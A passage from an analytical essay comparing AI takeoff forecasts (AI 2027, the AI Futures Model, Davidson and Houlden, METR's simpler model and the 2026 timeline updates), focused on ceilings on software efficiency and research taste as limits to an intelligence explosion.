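| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, median | 11.5 | 55% |
| Redwood Research, main guess | 12.5 | 65% |

In the last column, every ceiling between 6 and 16 OOMs is equally likely, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. The column also assumes their starting point is equivalent to the superhuman researcher, which is roughly true, since both have 30 times as many workers, each thinking or working 30 times as fast.

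Whether the forecast's assumption is safe therefore depends on a conversion rate that nobody has measured. Davidson and Houlden's accounting leaves room for superintelligence even under their lowest ceiling, but the newer model's accounting rules it out on fixed hardware under more than half of their ceilings. GATE's cap of four OOMs would be too low for superintelligence in the last two rows and probably the first, because it starts in 2025 and developers would use up some of it before AI takes over research. Kokotajlo and Lifland had to reject that cap for their forecast to work.

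A modest chance of a low ceiling would noticeably change the results. Suppose 20% of runs could never reach superintelligence and the rest kept the published distribution. The median length of the last step would rise from two months to about eight. At 30%, it would be more than two years, and above 50%, the median run would never finish. The effect would be smaller if some of the slow runs in that distribution already represent low ceilings.

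### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the team replaced the milestone arithmetic with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The new model tracks coding and research taste separately and lets the company's supply of chips grow. The milestones are now points on a curve, and the last stage ends with AI levelling off at "the limits of intelligence", a ceiling that the old formula could not represent.

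One such limit in the documentation concerns research taste. In a discussion of the model, a reader pointed out that its equations make taste rise exponentially with skill. At the model's rate, an AI nine standard deviations above the median human researcher would have ideas about 50 times as good, and the reader did not know whether that was realistic. A developer replied that limits on taste make the growth slower than exponential in practice, but that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range.

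Unlike Davidson and Houlden's ceiling on software efficiency, a limit on research taste does not stop researchers from making software more efficient. But once taste stops improving, those gains no longer make researchers better at finding further improvements.

Research taste matters so much in the model because a shortage of experiments limits the speedup from coding. Lifland recalls in AXRP that an infinite supply of coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a very fast explosion has to come mostly from taste. Lifland adds that taste also has a limit.

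According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the limits of intelligence usually slow progress to superintelligence only a little. This implies that the limits are well beyond superintelligence in most runs, so the newer model usually still makes the same assumption as AI 2027.

The authors leave the limits out when they calculate whether improving taste could sustain an explosion by itself. Lifland explains the condition with two numbers. M is how many OOMs of research effort the company gains, through better taste, from each OOM of software efficiency. β is how many OOMs of cumulative research each OOM of software efficiency costs. Progress accelerates if M is greater than β. The median values are 0.248 and 0.315, so each doubling of research speed takes

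2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.21

times as long as the one before, and taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The authors attribute most of the change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

The uncertainty is large. Taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027. This calculation ignores the limits, so the 38% counts every simulation in which acceleration begins, though the limits would eventually end it in all of them.

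The model also gives a 38% chance that the whole takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, is at least as fast as AI 2027's median. The match with the other 38% is a coincidence. The takeoff figure reflects growing computation, continued gains in coding and the limits of intelligence. Davidson and Houlden, who hold computation fixed and give software an explicit ceiling, put the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median at about 20%.

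With Lifland's settings, 26% of runs get from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design and manufacture. In other runs, the intelligence explosion stops early, and AI reaches superintelligence only after computing power has grown further.

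Growing computation also makes a successful run weaker evidence of a high software ceiling. In the AI 2027 forecast, reaching superintelligence requires a high enough software ceiling on fixed chips. In the newer model, a company can get there with better software and a hundred times as many chips, so a run that reaches superintelligence in 2036 is little evidence of how far software could have gone on the chips of 2030. Fizzled runs are no more informative, because a fizzle can happen far below any ceiling.

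### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to test. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) proposes an alternative with 8. It criticises the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to one assumption about how quickly AI learns to handle longer coding tasks, which can move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In most of the simpler model's runs, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10,000,000 times as efficient by 2035 (a gain of 3 to 7 OOMs). That would be enough for superintelligence under some of the conversions in the table and far too little under others. METR presents its model as a forecast of when automation arrives, and the model doesn't treat taste and coding as separate skills.

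The team's first revision mainly changed when they expect the takeoff to start. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Small changes to Kokotajlo's other inputs also made the takeoff he forecasts slightly faster.

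The August revision made bigger changes to the takeoff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model had previously let a company benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI with them. The revised model now simulates that training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The training run imposes a minimum generation time of the kind Ord expects, which limits the takeoff's speed without lowering the ceiling.

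In the same update, Lifland raised his estimates of research taste because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. He raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and his ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo kept his values of 3 and 4, and Brendan Halstead, giving estimates for the first time, chose 2.69 and 4.35.

These differences are large enough to change whether progress accelerates. If β stays at 0.315 and M rises in proportion, Lifland's new values make each doubling take about 7% longer than the last, down from 21%. Kokotajlo's values make each doubling about 11% shorter and Halstead's about 8% shorter, so at both their medians taste alone would sustain an explosion until progress reached the limits. Faster improvement also reduces the software gains needed for superintelligence. At Kokotajlo's rate, the five jumps would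 require about 8 OOMs instead of 11.5, and only a fifth of Davidson and Houlden's ceilings would be too low.

Halstead makes two further adjustments for things the model omits. In a quarter of his runs, he imposes a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, to allow for unknown delays. He also randomly limits this period to two, five or ten years, or leaves it unlimited, because automated chip-making could speed up a slow takeoff. So in three-quarters of his runs, AI reaches expert level within a decade of automated coding even if software progress stalls. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, leaving out the automation of hardware research makes takeoffs longer than five years look too likely.

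In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that each generation of AI might expect a better one to replace it. Lifland answered that intelligence has limits. When Filan said it might take a very long time to reach them, Lifland replied that he and his colleagues didn't expect that. His median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was roughly ten.

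Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts again on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

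This is evidence that the takeoff could start soon and that AI can already speed up research considerably. It has little bearing on the last two steps, which need software to improve far beyond the superhuman researcher. The team's scorecard for the scenario has little bearing on them either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. The predictions they could grade are about the period before AI takes over research, when progress would have looked the same whether the ceiling was just above human level or far beyond superintelligence.
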